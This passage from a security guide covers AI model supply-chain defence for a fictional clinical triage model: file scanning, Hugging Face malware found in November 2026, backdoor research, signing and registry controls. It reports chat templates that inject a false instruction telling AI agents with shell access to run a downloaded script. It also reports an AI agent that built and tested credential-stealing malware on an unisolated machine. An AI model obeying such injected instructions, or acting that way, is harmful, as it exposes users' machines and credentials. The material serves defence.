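No tool in the table detects every malicious file with few false alarms when tested on files its makers did not choose. But the tools fail in different cases, and the company can use several at once. Ana would start with a SafeTensors copy and refuse custom code. If only a pickle exists, a colleague can convert it once, using the restricted loader on a disposable machine with no network connection or credentials, while a monitor records what happens. The company then keeps the converted file and deletes the original, so nobody needs to open a pickle again.

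### Two attacks in November 2026

Two campaigns that came to light within days of each other got past much of this, mainly because they depended less on pickle.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which the security site Malspark ran on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts. By the next day, the models had 2,428 downloads in total. "Victims" in the title is an overstatement, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and downloading the files did no harm by itself.

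All five were GGUF files, which people often run on their own computers. A GGUF file holds both the weights and the chat template. Its header specifies where the weights end, and programs that load the file ignore anything after that point.

According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026), an account called Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected companies to release soon. The other two held "uncensored" language models, each with a Windows program hidden after the weights. For four days the models' chat templates were clean, so nothing in the files could start the malware.

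On 26 November the account replaced both templates. The new ones made the models open every answer with a line for the user to paste into a Windows command window. Pasting it would unpack and start the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam images, look for cryptocurrency wallets, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. The two models had 1,946 downloads.

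The other account, timdedid, published three models with 482 downloads. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the models' templates inserted a false system instruction ordering any AI agent with command-line access to download a script and run it. Malspark could not recover the later part of that attack, so what it would have done is not publicly known.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files, which contained no pickle. Monitoring the models as they loaded would also have detected nothing unusual, since the harm began only when a person or an agent followed the text. Simpler checks would have worked. Anyone can compare a GGUF file's length with the end of the weights recorded in its header, and Ben can read a chat template in a few minutes. SafeTensors leaves no room to hide data after the weights, because its loader rejects any file with leftover bytes.

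The four-day delay is another reason a company should scan the exact version it will use and pin the model to that version's digest, since a clean report from 23 November does not cover the template of 26 November.

JFrog, a software security company, found the other campaign on 24 November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the company's findings. A new account had published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, whose files were a program for stealing credentials. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. The agent was ARTEX, an offensive security tool, running on GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

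The attack had three ways in. The configuration file pointed to malicious Python code, two pickle files held the same code, and the chat template contained code meant to escape its sandbox. Once running, the malicious code collected passwords and keys from the machine's memory and settings and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. This traffic would look normal, because a company that downloads models has to let its machines contact Hugging Face. A firewall rule that allows downloads from the site but blocks uploads would have stopped the theft.

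The program ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the machine that had created it. The agent had tested its own malware without isolating it, and published its operator's OpenAI key and database password.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights, so there was no pickle for a scanner to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. This version looked for the folders and databases of what seems to be a particular model-serving system. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone else had lost data.

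Current default settings would have blocked most of this. PyTorch's restricted loader rejects the pickle files, and Hugging Face's own software runs templates in a sandbox. The custom code would have worked only for people who had allowed it. The company should therefore leave that option off. If it ever needs a model with custom code, Ben should read the code first, as he would read Ana's. The attempt is worrying because it took so little effort. An agent produced three routes of attack and a revised version within a day, and a competent operator would have isolated the test.

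### False alarms on a public site and in a small company

Suppose Malspark had used a scanner that catches every malicious model and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones. On the whole of Hugging Face it would have flagged

0.01 × 3,273,384 ≈ 32,700 harmless repositories,

along with the five malicious ones. A flagged repository would have about a 0.015% chance of being malicious. If an analyst needed ten minutes for each, checking them all would take about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. The scanner is very accurate by ordinary standards, and almost all of its alarms are false because malicious models are so rare. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

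Malspark searched for tampered templates and hidden data, so the five it found are not a count of all malicious models on the site. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models in 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face, and Digregorio and colleagues found 23 in 77,974 files. Both rates are roughly one in 3,000. At that rate, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of safe files would produce about 30 false alarms for each malicious one.

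According to figures that Digregorio and colleagues cite, the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories by April 2025 and reported unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models. That is about 3.7%, around a hundred times the share that the other studies found to be malicious. Most of these warnings probably concern models that could carry an attack but do not.

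People learn to ignore such warnings. Nguyen and colleagues found that 3,757 of the 16,977 flagged models in their study (22.1%) still appeared in the code of at least one open-source project. One was a sentiment-analysis model with more than 655,000 downloads and references in 449 repositories. In the common usage patterns they extracted, no developer checked a model's origin before loading it.

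The triage-7 company has a much easier problem. If it admits 36 outside models a year, then with a 1% false-alarm rate it would investigate a harmless model about once every three years. Even with the 37.8% rate of the strictest tools in the table, it would have about 14 false alarms a year. If each took Ben two hours, he would spend less than four working days a year on them. Often he would not need to investigate, because Ana could choose a SafeTensors copy or a different model.

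If one model in 3,000 is malicious and Ana picks at random, the company has about a 1.2% chance of picking one in a year. Her real risk is probably lower because she would choose well-known models, unless an attacker is targeting the company. Most alarms will still be false at this scale. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a flagged model has only about a 3% chance of being malicious. But a false alarm takes up two hours, while a miss could mean the hospital loses its patients' messages. A small company can therefore use strict settings that would overwhelm a public site with alarms. It should refuse flagged files by default and require someone to justify any exception.

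### What file scanning cannot see

All these tools look for code that attacks the computer. Digregorio and colleagues state that attacks on a model's predictions are outside their scope. For example, someone could plant a *backdoor* by training the base model to call a message "routine" whenever it contains a certain phrase, called the trigger. The weights would still be ordinary numbers in an ordinary file, so the model would pass every scan in this section.

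Ben is unlikely to find the trigger by testing. If the trigger is any three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000³, or a trillion, possibilities. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take about 32 years.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no practical test can detect a backdoor. Their first construction works for any classifier. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid digital signature made with the attacker's private key, in which case the attacker chooses the output. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, and cryptographers believe that forgery is infeasible.

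That proof does not cover a tester who can read the weights, since the signature check might be visible there. The other result covers this case for certain simple kinds of model. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in such a model that stays hidden even from someone with the full weights and the training data. Nobody has proved the same for large language models trained in the usual way, so the theorems do not show that every backdoor in a model like triage-7 is undetectable. They do rule out a scanner that could certify any given model as free of backdoors.

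Researchers have detected backdoors under more favourable conditions. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested models in which the company had planted backdoors. Given one case where a model was about to misbehave and one where it was not, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. But the signal appears only when the trigger is present, so the method could serve as an alarm on Chloe's servers but would not help Ben find an unknown trigger before release. Anthropic also warned that artificial backdoors may be easier to detect than ones that arise in other ways.

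*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that searches for the backdoor triggers themselves. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so the scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then searches those fragments for phrases that cause unusual internal activity. It identified 36 of 41 models trained to give one fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a small sample, and a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would pass all 13 about one time in twenty. The method needs access to the weights, which the company has. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and a backdoor that makes a model's medical judgement slightly worse would be harder to find.

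Training the model further may not remove a backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and then applied the standard safety training of the time. The backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. Ana therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on the company's messages has removed any backdoor from the model she downloaded.

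For triage-7, running a trigger scanner on the base model is worth the computing time because a hit would be valuable. A clean result should change Ben's opinion only a little. When he records the scan results the release needs to enter production, he should include each tool's version, the files it examined and what it looked for. He can support the claim "no code found that runs on loading" but not the claim "safe".

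## Signing models and recording how they were made

Ben's tests and scans apply to one exact set of files. Before the release moves on, the company has to record which files are in that set, so that Chloe can check she has the same ones. It also has to record where they came from. A signed list of the files' digests is enough for Chloe's check. Recording their origin requires signed statements about the training run, which are harder to make trustworthy.

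### Signing triage-7

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people can mix and match files that are signed separately. If the company signed each of the six files separately, an attacker could pair triage-7's weights with triage-6's chat template, and every signature would be valid even though nobody had tested the combination.

A *manifest* avoids this. It is a list of all the files in a release with their digests, and one signature on the list covers the whole set. For triage-7, the process would go like this:

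1. After Ben approves the release, the signing program computes the SHA-256 digest of each file.
2. It writes the names and digests into a manifest, using a fixed order and layout so that the same files always give the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves both in a small separate file. The model files stay as they were.
4. Chloe's server downloads everything, then checks that the signature matches the manifest and comes from the signer it expects.
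5. The server computes the digests of the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest.

Suppose someone changes one byte of the chat template after step 3. With invented digests, cut to four characters, Chloe's server would find this:

| File | Digest in the manifest | Digest on the server |
|---|---|---|
| First weight file | `4be1` | `4be1` |
| Second weight file | `a07c` | `a07c` |
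| Tokenizer | `5d92` | `5d92` |
| Configuration file | `c318` | `c318` |
| Chat template | `91c7` | `e03a` |
| Serving-settings file | `0f6b` | `0f6b` |

The signature check in step 4 still passes because nobody has changed the manifest. The comparison in step 5 fails only on the template, so Chloe knows to check the template.

An attacker who understands this will change the manifest as well:

| What the attacker does | Signature matches manifest | Signer is the expected one | Digests match files |
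|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the template | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Also changes the template's digest in the manifest | **No** | Cannot tell | Yes |
| Also signs the new manifest with their own key | Yes | **No** | Yes |

The last row shows why Chloe's server must know in advance whose signature to accept. A program that only checks whether a signature is valid would accept the attacker's signature. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for a widely used signing tool, verification has no sensible default for the expected signer, so each user has to configure it.

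### Files that the manifest leaves out

A signature protects only the files in the manifest. If the signing program hashed only the two weight files, someone could add the template backdoor that Fogel and colleagues built, and every check would pass. If it left out the settings file, someone could raise the temperature or point the server to another tokenizer.

Added files matter too. For example, vLLM would apply an added `generation_config.json` by default. A verifier that compares the whole folder with the manifest will detect a new file, but Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option to ignore files that aren't in the manifest. If Chloe turned it on to silence a warning about a stray log file, the verifier would also ignore a new `generation_config.json`.

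Some exclusions are harmless. IBM's *Signature verification* has users skip two paths that are used by the version control program Git and never read by the serving program. A reasonable rule is to exclude a file only if the serving program cannot read it.

The serving container and Chloe's settings are outside the model folder, so a tool that signs only that folder will miss them. Before signing, the company can add a copy of the settings and a small file with the container's digest to the folder, and have the server check that it starts with exactly that container and those settings. When Chloe changes a setting, the signing program hashes only the small settings file, reuses the other digests from the last signed manifest, and signs the new list.

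### The OpenSSF format and its choice of keys

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works with any kind of model file because the signature is kept separately. The signature file has three layers: an innermost manifest, an envelope that joins the manifest to its signature, and an outer bundle that adds whatever a verifier needs, such as a certificate.

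OMS lets the company choose which key to use. The simplest option is a private key that the company holds itself. This requires no outside service, but the company must update every server when the key changes.

A larger organisation may already issue its own certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular person or system. Chloe's servers would trust the company's root certificate and use it to verify the others, so the company could replace a signing key without reconfiguring the servers.

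Sigstore, an open-source project, removes the long-lived key altogether:

1. The signing job obtains an OIDC identity token, as it would to upload files to the registry.
2. It creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to Sigstore's certificate authority, along with the token.
3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the job's identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
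4. The job signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log and returns proof that the entry is there.

Chloe's server can check the signature years later because the log shows that the job signed while its certificate was valid. Since the log supplies the date instead of the signer, someone who steals a key can't put a false date on a signature.

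For a job on GitHub Actions, the identity in the certificate includes the repository, workflow file and branch, so Chloe can apply the registry's narrow upload rule to signatures too. Neither rule would stop an attacker inside the release job.

### For and against a public log

Sigstore's log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. The log combines the digests of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one *root digest* is left. Altering any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is present, the log supplies one digest for each round of pairing. A log with a billion entries (roughly 2³⁰) needs about 30 rounds, so the proof is about a kilobyte.

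Google (2025) supports public logging of model signatures because anyone can audit the log. The log records a bad signature but does not block it, and the company will find out only if someone watches the log for the company's identity, as Sigstore advises. Google's argument that logging rules out split-view attacks, in which one user secretly receives a different model from everybody else, is therefore a little too strong. So is the claim in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* that logging stops a rogue insider from releasing models under the company's name.

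A public log is still valuable because intruders cannot delete entries from it. On 21 October 2026, in the second of LiteLLM's two compromises that year, the attacker deleted the project's records of the malicious release within about 15 minutes of publishing it, but an entry in a public log would have survived.

The log's permanence is a drawback for an unreleased model. The log shows who signed something and when, though it does not contain the weights. If the company trained a children's version in a repository called `triage-paediatric`, competitors could learn about it months before the launch and see from the entry dates how often the company was producing new versions. If Ben signed with his own account, his email address would stay in the log forever.

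The signing tool also works with a private Sigstore installation, which has its own log. The person who runs it could replace the whole log with a clean one. To guard against this, the company can send the log's root digest to the hospital every night. The digests would reveal nothing about the entries, but a rewritten log would no longer match those the hospital had received. This arrangement seems a better fit for triage-7 than the public log, which is most useful for models that strangers download.

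### What it costs to hash a large model

Suppose a server can hash 2 GB per second. Triage-7's weights then take

10 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 5 seconds,

and the smaller files add almost nothing. A model of 1 TB takes 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. Nobody will mind five seconds when a server starts. Eight minutes is a nuisance if the company is adding servers to cope with a sudden rush, and someone will suggest skipping the check.

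Hashing time also depends on the hash function. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor took 26 seconds with the slowest function tested to hash GPT2-XL, an older language model of 8.6 GB. At that speed, triage-7 would take 30 seconds and the 1 TB model about 50 minutes.

The OMS tool can hash pieces of a large file in parallel, so eight processor cores could in principle reduce the hashing time from 500 seconds to about 63. To keep up, the disks would have to deliver 16 GB per second, which is faster than many disks can read.

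Gan and Ghodsi move the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), where the weights have to be loaded anyway. Their system, Sentry, divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes thousands of them at once. It then combines the hashes in pairs until a single digest remains, as a transparency log does. The version that was usually fastest hashes the weights in place and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

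The headline speed-up of 269 times is the best case, measured on GPT2-XL with the SHA3 hash function. With SHA-256, the gain was between 1.1 and 30 times on the main test GPU, depending on the model and method, and up to 52 times on a data-centre GPU. SHA-256 gains less because modern processors have special instructions for it. The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well Sentry would handle a 1 TB model spread over many GPUs.

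Sentry's timing may be more useful than its speed. It checks the weights after they reach the GPU's memory, so an attacker can't swap the file between the check and the loading. But it checks only the weights, so Chloe would still need an ordinary manifest for the template, tokenizer and settings.

### Recording the training run

A signed manifest can show that Chloe has the weights Ben approved, but not how Ana made them. Showing that requires an *attestation*, a signed statement about an artifact. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends tying every claim to the identity that makes it, so that users can decide whose claims to believe. The build service might sign an attestation listing the data and code that produced triage-7's weights, and Ben might sign one giving the model's score on a safety test. If the score turned out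 to be false, it could be traced to him.

The in-toto framework, which records the steps of software production, provides a common form for these statements. Each has a *subject* (the names and digests of the files it describes), a *predicate type* (the kind of claim) and a *predicate* (the claim itself). An OMS signature is an in-toto statement. ralphbean notes in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that provenance and lists of components can use the same form with different predicates.

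A useful training record for triage-7 would have these fields:

| Field | Content for triage-7 | What the company could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Data digests | One for each dataset | Which models used a dataset that later proved to be poisoned |
| Code commit | The exact version of the training code | Whether Ben had reviewed the code that ran |
| Base model | Name and digest of the model Ana downloaded | Whether it was the copy that passed the scans |
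| Settings and environment | Number of passes through the data, batch size, digest of the training container | Whether someone changed the procedure |
| Machine identity | The verified identity of the build service | Whether the run took place on a locked build machine or on Ana's laptop |
| Output digests | One for each weight file | Which files the record describes |

The output digests matter most, because without them someone could attach an honest record to a different model.

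Data digests are awkward when datasets change. If a patient withdraws consent, the company has to delete that patient's messages, and an ordinary digest would then require hashing the whole dataset again. For datasets, Sentry uses a lattice hash, which turns each item into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. For two sets of messages with nothing in common,

digest(*A* and *B*) = digest(*A*) + digest(*B*),

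so the company can subtract the deleted messages from the total. The order of the items makes no difference to the sum, which suits training programs that shuffle their data.

The build service has to make the record during training. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can reconstruct it afterwards, because repeating the run gives different weights. CoSAI and the national cyber agencies advise signing as soon as training ends, and CoSAI also recommends signing again at publication. For triage-7, that means one signature from the build service on the new weights and another on the full bundle after Ben's approval.

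*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype training platform that writes and signs such records itself. Producing a record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training had lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Users can upload data, models and settings but cannot run their own code, because code on the same machine might falsify the record. The prototype handles only a few simple kinds of training, and Ana could not have made triage-7 on it. It also does not check the content of the data, so a poisoned dataset in a valid format would still get a valid record.

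### SLSA's build levels

The triage-7 company has to let Ana's code run, so it needs another way to keep that code from tampering with the record. SLSA covers this in its build track, which is separate from the source track that governs code review:

| Build level | What it requires | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A consistent build process and a provenance record | Honest mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong version of the code | Anyone can forge the record |
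| 2 | A dedicated build platform that runs the job and signs the record | Changes to the files or the record after the build | A malicious job may steal the signing key or interfere with another job |
| 3 | Strong isolation between jobs, and a signing key that no job can reach | Forging the record from inside a job; one job tampering with another, including through a shared cache | Bad code or data, or a compromised platform |

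If Ana trained triage-7 on her laptop and wrote down what she did, the company would be at level 1. At level 3, her code could still ruin its own output, but it could not falsify the record of which code and data went in. The company already meets part of level 3 because its build machines bar logins and erase themselves after each run. To reach level 3, it would still have to move the record-keeping and the signing key out of the training job.

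In 2023, Google argued that developers can apply SLSA to models without a special version of it, because training is a kind of build and data is one of its dependencies. It acknowledged that SLSA needed better ways to describe datasets and pretrained models. It also recommended existing SLSA platforms only for models that train without GPUs, which excludes triage-7.

### Partial substitutes for rebuilding

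Because training does not repeat exactly, the company cannot check the build platform by rebuilding triage-7 and comparing digests, so it needs something else.

The easiest substitute is to rerun only the repeatable steps. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating the steps that always give the same output, such as preparing the data, converting file formats and quantizing the weights, from training, which doesn't. The company could start now by having a second person redo the repeatable steps for triage-7 on a clean machine and compare digests. It would then have to rely on the build service's record only for the training run.

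Cesarano and Monperrus also discuss retraining the model and checking whether the result falls within the normal range of variation. This doubles the computing bill, and I don't expect it to catch a careful attacker, since a model with a backdoor that doesn't activate in tests would look normal.

Special hardware can provide evidence of how a model was trained. A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory, and the processor signs a statement identifying the software that was started. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) presents EVOLVE, a system that uses such machines to prove which operations a machine-learning job carried out. This protects the record from the company's own administrators, but everyone has to trust the processor's maker. Vandendriessche and colleagues chose not to require such hardware, partly because of its cost and partly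 because researchers have found ways to extract secrets from earlier versions.

A zero-knowledge proof shows, without revealing the data, that someone performed a calculation correctly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines such a proof with a provenance record. The record fixes which datasets were eligible, and the proof shows which batches and updates the training used. A hospital could in principle confirm that the company trained only on approved messages, without reading them. Producing such a proof usually takes far more computing than the calculation itself, so using one for triage-7 is a future possibility that is not yet planned.

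New schemes for proving how a model was trained deserve some suspicion, because researchers published attacks on an earlier one, proof-of-learning, in 2022 and 2023. In that scheme, the trainer saved intermediate versions of the weights so that a checker could repeat short parts of the training run. Even a perfect proof shows only that a certain procedure ran on certain data, which may have been poisoned.

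### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials extends a software bill of materials to cover datasets, base models and training settings. It lists what went into a model, while provenance describes how the model was made. The list is most useful when someone discovers a problem in one of those components. If researchers find a backdoor in Ana's base model, a company with dozens of products can search its lists for every model built on it.

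Public models rarely come with enough information to make a good AI bill of materials. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, automatically generated these lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 69. Only 39% named any dataset, and 25% gave training settings. The scores partly reflect the generating tool, which left two fields empty for every model. The scoring checks only whether a field has an entry, so a false entry counts as much as a true one.

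### A genuine signature on malware

In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, a popular Python library for image-recognition models. PyPI's analysis describes two routes. The attackers first poisoned a cache that the project's GitHub pipeline used when building releases. The pipeline then built and published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 in the normal way, with genuine signed records of where they came from. Later, the attackers used an old PyPI token that the project had not cancelled to upload versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly, without any such records.

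A user who required a valid attestation from the project's release workflow would have rejected the later pair but installed the earlier one. Reading the project's public source code would not have revealed the miner either, because it was not there. SLSA build level 3 requires isolation between jobs, which is intended to prevent this kind of cache poisoning.

The attestations still helped investigators work out what had happened. They showed that the first malicious versions came through the real pipeline, which pointed to the build. The later ones had no attestations, which suggested a stolen token.

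Cesarano and Monperrus cite LiteLLM as an example of a compromised pipeline that issues valid signatures. Ultralytics is a clearer example, because LiteLLM's attackers in March uploaded their files directly with a stolen token. Cesarano and Monperrus are still right that SLSA and in-toto only move trust from the file to whoever signs the statement. An attacker who controls the training machines can therefore get valid provenance for a poisoned model. Google likewise says that signing protects users provided the training infrastructure is not compromised.

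A signature also does not show that a model is good. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating provenance or a bill of materials as proof of safety or of human approval. If Ben missed a backdoor in the base model, the signed model would still contain it. Old signatures stay valid, so an attacker could put a genuine copy of triage-5 back into service with its known faults unless Chloe's server also checks the version.

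### Who signs models today

According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has used OMS to sign every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs each model just before publication, so the signature can reveal changes made between the catalogue and the customer, but not those made between training and publication.

IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 models it publishes on Hugging Face. NVIDIA started signing models about six months before IBM did, so IBM's claim that these were the world's first cryptographically signed models, reported in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025), cannot be right. In its instructions for checking the signatures, IBM still describes the feature as experimental and warns that it may change.

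Public hubs have moved more slowly. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, in which the hub automatically signed each model with the uploader's identity during upload. Developers would have nothing new to learn, which is probably the only way to get most of them to sign. But such a signature proves only that a certain account uploaded the file, so a thief who took over the account could upload signed models too.

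Signing was also uncommon in open-source software generally when researchers last measured it on a large scale. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) covered Hugging Face and three registries for ordinary software and containers. It found that most packages had no signature and that the quality of existing signatures varied over time, according to the summary in *Software Signing* by Kalu, Torres-Arias and Davis.

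The base model Ana wants will therefore often be unsigned. Pinning the digest of the copy that passed the scans protects the company from later changes, but not from tampering that happened before she downloaded it.

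## Protecting the model registry

The model registry stores Triage-7's files, their signed manifest, the record of the training run and the base model Ana downloaded. Chloe's deployment service installs whichever version the registry lists as approved for production. Anyone who can change that listing can therefore replace the model that reads patients' messages without access to a production server.

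### Six permissions to keep apart

Registry software often groups its permissions into broad roles such as "reader" and "editor". For a release, the company needs to separate six of them:

| Permission | Who should have it | What someone could do by misusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload a version | Build service | Add a malicious candidate |
| Edit metadata (descriptions, test notes) | Build service, from a file that Ben has reviewed | Hide a failed test or misstate a model's origin |
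| Approve | Ben, in a separate approval record | Pass a model that nobody tested |
| Promote | A small program that first checks Ben's approval | Send an unapproved version towards production |
| Delete | Two administrators together, after a waiting period | Remove triage-6, so that Chloe has nothing to roll back to |
| Read | Staff for the entries; only the pipeline's programs for the weights | Steal the weights |

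Editing metadata can be the most dangerous of the six, although it looks the most harmless. If the registry stores "approved" as an ordinary metadata field on triage-7's page, anyone allowed to correct a typo in the description can also approve the model. Ben's approvals therefore belong in a record that metadata editors cannot change.

A registry that refuses to overwrite triage-7 may still let someone delete it and upload different files under the same name, which has the same effect. The registry should never allow a deleted version's name to be reused. Monitoring registry changes, as NIST's AI profile recommends under PO.5.1, would reveal the swap, but possibly only after a server had loaded the new files.

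### Labels that move

Unlike a label such as "latest" or "production", a digest cannot be moved from one version to another. The digest of triage-7's manifest identifies the whole release.

Suppose Chloe has eight servers and has set the deployment service to install whatever carries the label "production". With invented digests, a week could go like this:

| Day | What happens | "production" points to | Servers running `7c1e` | Servers running `b90d` |
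|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ben approves triage-7, and the label moves to it | `7c1e` | 8 | 0 |
| Tuesday | An engineer moves the label to an experimental copy by mistake | `b90d` | 8 | 0 |
| Thursday | A power fault restarts two servers | `b90d` | 6 | 2 |

Nobody would notice the mistake on Tuesday, when it happens. From Thursday, a quarter of the hospital's messages go to a model that nobody reviewed, even though all eight servers report that they are running the production version and no file has changed. An attacker could move the label on purpose, wait for a restart, and then move it back.

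If the deployment service's configuration contains the digest `7c1e` instead of the label "production", moving the label does not change which model the servers load. After the power fault, the two servers request `7c1e` and either receive exactly those files or fail to start. People can still use the label to find the current version. To release triage-8, Chloe proposes adding its digest to the configuration in place of the old one, and Ben approves the change.

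Fixing a digest also shuts out improvements. If the publisher of Ana's base model corrects a fault in the chat template, her copy keeps the fault. The serving container matters more, because its libraries regularly need security fixes. Suppose the company looks for updates once a week and takes a day to review each one. The average wait is then

7 ÷ 2 + 1 = 4.5 days.

Some of that delay is useful. The malicious LiteLLM packages of March were on PyPI for about two and a half hours, so a company with this schedule would probably never have installed them. But 4.5 days is too long when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, so the company needs its emergency route. Waiting also doesn't protect against a publisher who adds the harmful part in a later update, as happened with the models that Düzgün found in November. A fixed digest keeps such an update out until someone reviews it.

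A company that rents a model over the internet has no file to hash. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's `gpt-4o`, a name whose underlying model can change, and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, a fixed version. The provider can change the weights, prompts and safety filters behind the first name without notice. The paper recommends always using the fixed name, recording it with each run, and changing it only through change control. This is weaker than a digest because the customer has to trust the provider not to alter the dated version, but it does prevent ordinary updates from changing the model unexpectedly.

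### From candidate to production

Triage-7 moves through four separate stores, each with its own permissions:

| Store | Who can add files | What happens there | What must be true before the files move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Build service | The new files arrive with their training record | All files are present and match the build service's digests |
| Quarantine | Promotion program | Scanners and Ben's tests run on machines with no internet access or release credentials | The scans pass, Ben approves the exact digests, and the signing program signs the manifest |
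| Approved | Promotion program | The files wait, and nobody can change them | Ben has approved a deployment configuration that contains this manifest's digest |
| Production copy | Deployment service | Chloe's servers load the model | |

At each step, a program copies the files and recomputes their digests. It never rebuilds or repackages anything, because Ben would not have tested the result. If Ben finds that triage-7 labels chest pain "routine", triage-7 stays in quarantine, and Ana's corrected model enters the candidate store as a new version with a new digest.

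Chloe's servers load files from a production copy in her account instead of directly from the approved store. They can therefore restart while the registry is down, and a registry administrator cannot change the files they load.

Four copies of a 10 GB model take 40 GB, so twelve releases a year would need 480 GB, which is cheap to store. For a 1 TB model, each release would take 4 TB, so a team may prefer to keep one copy and change its permissions at each stage. However, one faulty permission rule could then give everyone who can upload candidates access to an approved model.

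### Why approval does not pass to a converted copy

Chloe may want a smaller triage-7 that fits on cheaper graphics processors. Storing each of its five billion numbers in four bits instead of sixteen would shrink it from 10 GB to 2.5 GB. The smaller copy has its own digests and may answer differently, so it is a new artifact. It should enter the candidate store unapproved, with a link to the version it came from.

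Ben may not have to repeat all his work. How much he can reuse depends on what the conversion did to the numbers:

| Change | Effect on the numbers | What Ben needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| New file format, same precision | None | Have a program compare every number with the original; scan the new file; run a short test |
| Quantization | Rounds nearly all of them | Have a second person repeat the conversion and compare digests; repeat the accuracy and safety tests |
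| Merging with another model | Mixes two sets of weights | Put the second model through intake; test the result as a new model |
| Adding an adapter | Leaves the original file unchanged but alters the model's behaviour | Test and approve the combination, not the adapter alone |

An adapter is the easiest of these to miss because it leaves Triage-7's weight files unchanged. The files still match their approved digests, so a check that covers only those files would pass.

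Fine-tuned models often inherit faults from their base model, so approval of the base model should not automatically extend to them. Nguyen and colleagues examined 24 fine-tuned versions of a popular sentiment-analysis model that had been flagged for its pickle file. Only four had switched to SafeTensors, and the rest still used pickle. Across the whole study, a public database had flagged 43 of the 419 derivatives, about 10%. The true share could well be higher, since most of the 24 versions they examined closely had never been scanned.

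### Bringing in an outside model

Developers often load a model by putting its public name in their code, which makes the program fetch it from Hugging Face when it runs. The company can replace this habit with an *internal mirror*, its own store of outside models that have passed its checks. Ana's request for a new base model would go through these steps:

1. Ana gives the model's full name, including the publisher.
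2. A colleague confirms that the account belongs to that publisher, preferably by following a link from the publisher's own website.
3. An intake program downloads one exact revision into quarantine, with custom code turned off.
4. The program records the publisher, the model's name, the revision, the date and the digest of every file.
5. If the scans and Ben's review find nothing wrong, the promotion program copies the files to the mirror.

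The build machines then load models only from the mirror, and the company can block their access to Hugging Face altogether.

The revision is a code calculated from the repository's contents at one moment, so it identifies those contents as a digest does. Recording the source also helps if Hugging Face later removes a malicious model, because a mirror will keep supplying its copy until someone notices. The company can search its records for the publisher's name and find every affected file in minutes. It should also search its containers, because Nguyen and colleagues found five repositories that shipped the flagged sentiment model inside production container images.

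### Abandoned publisher names

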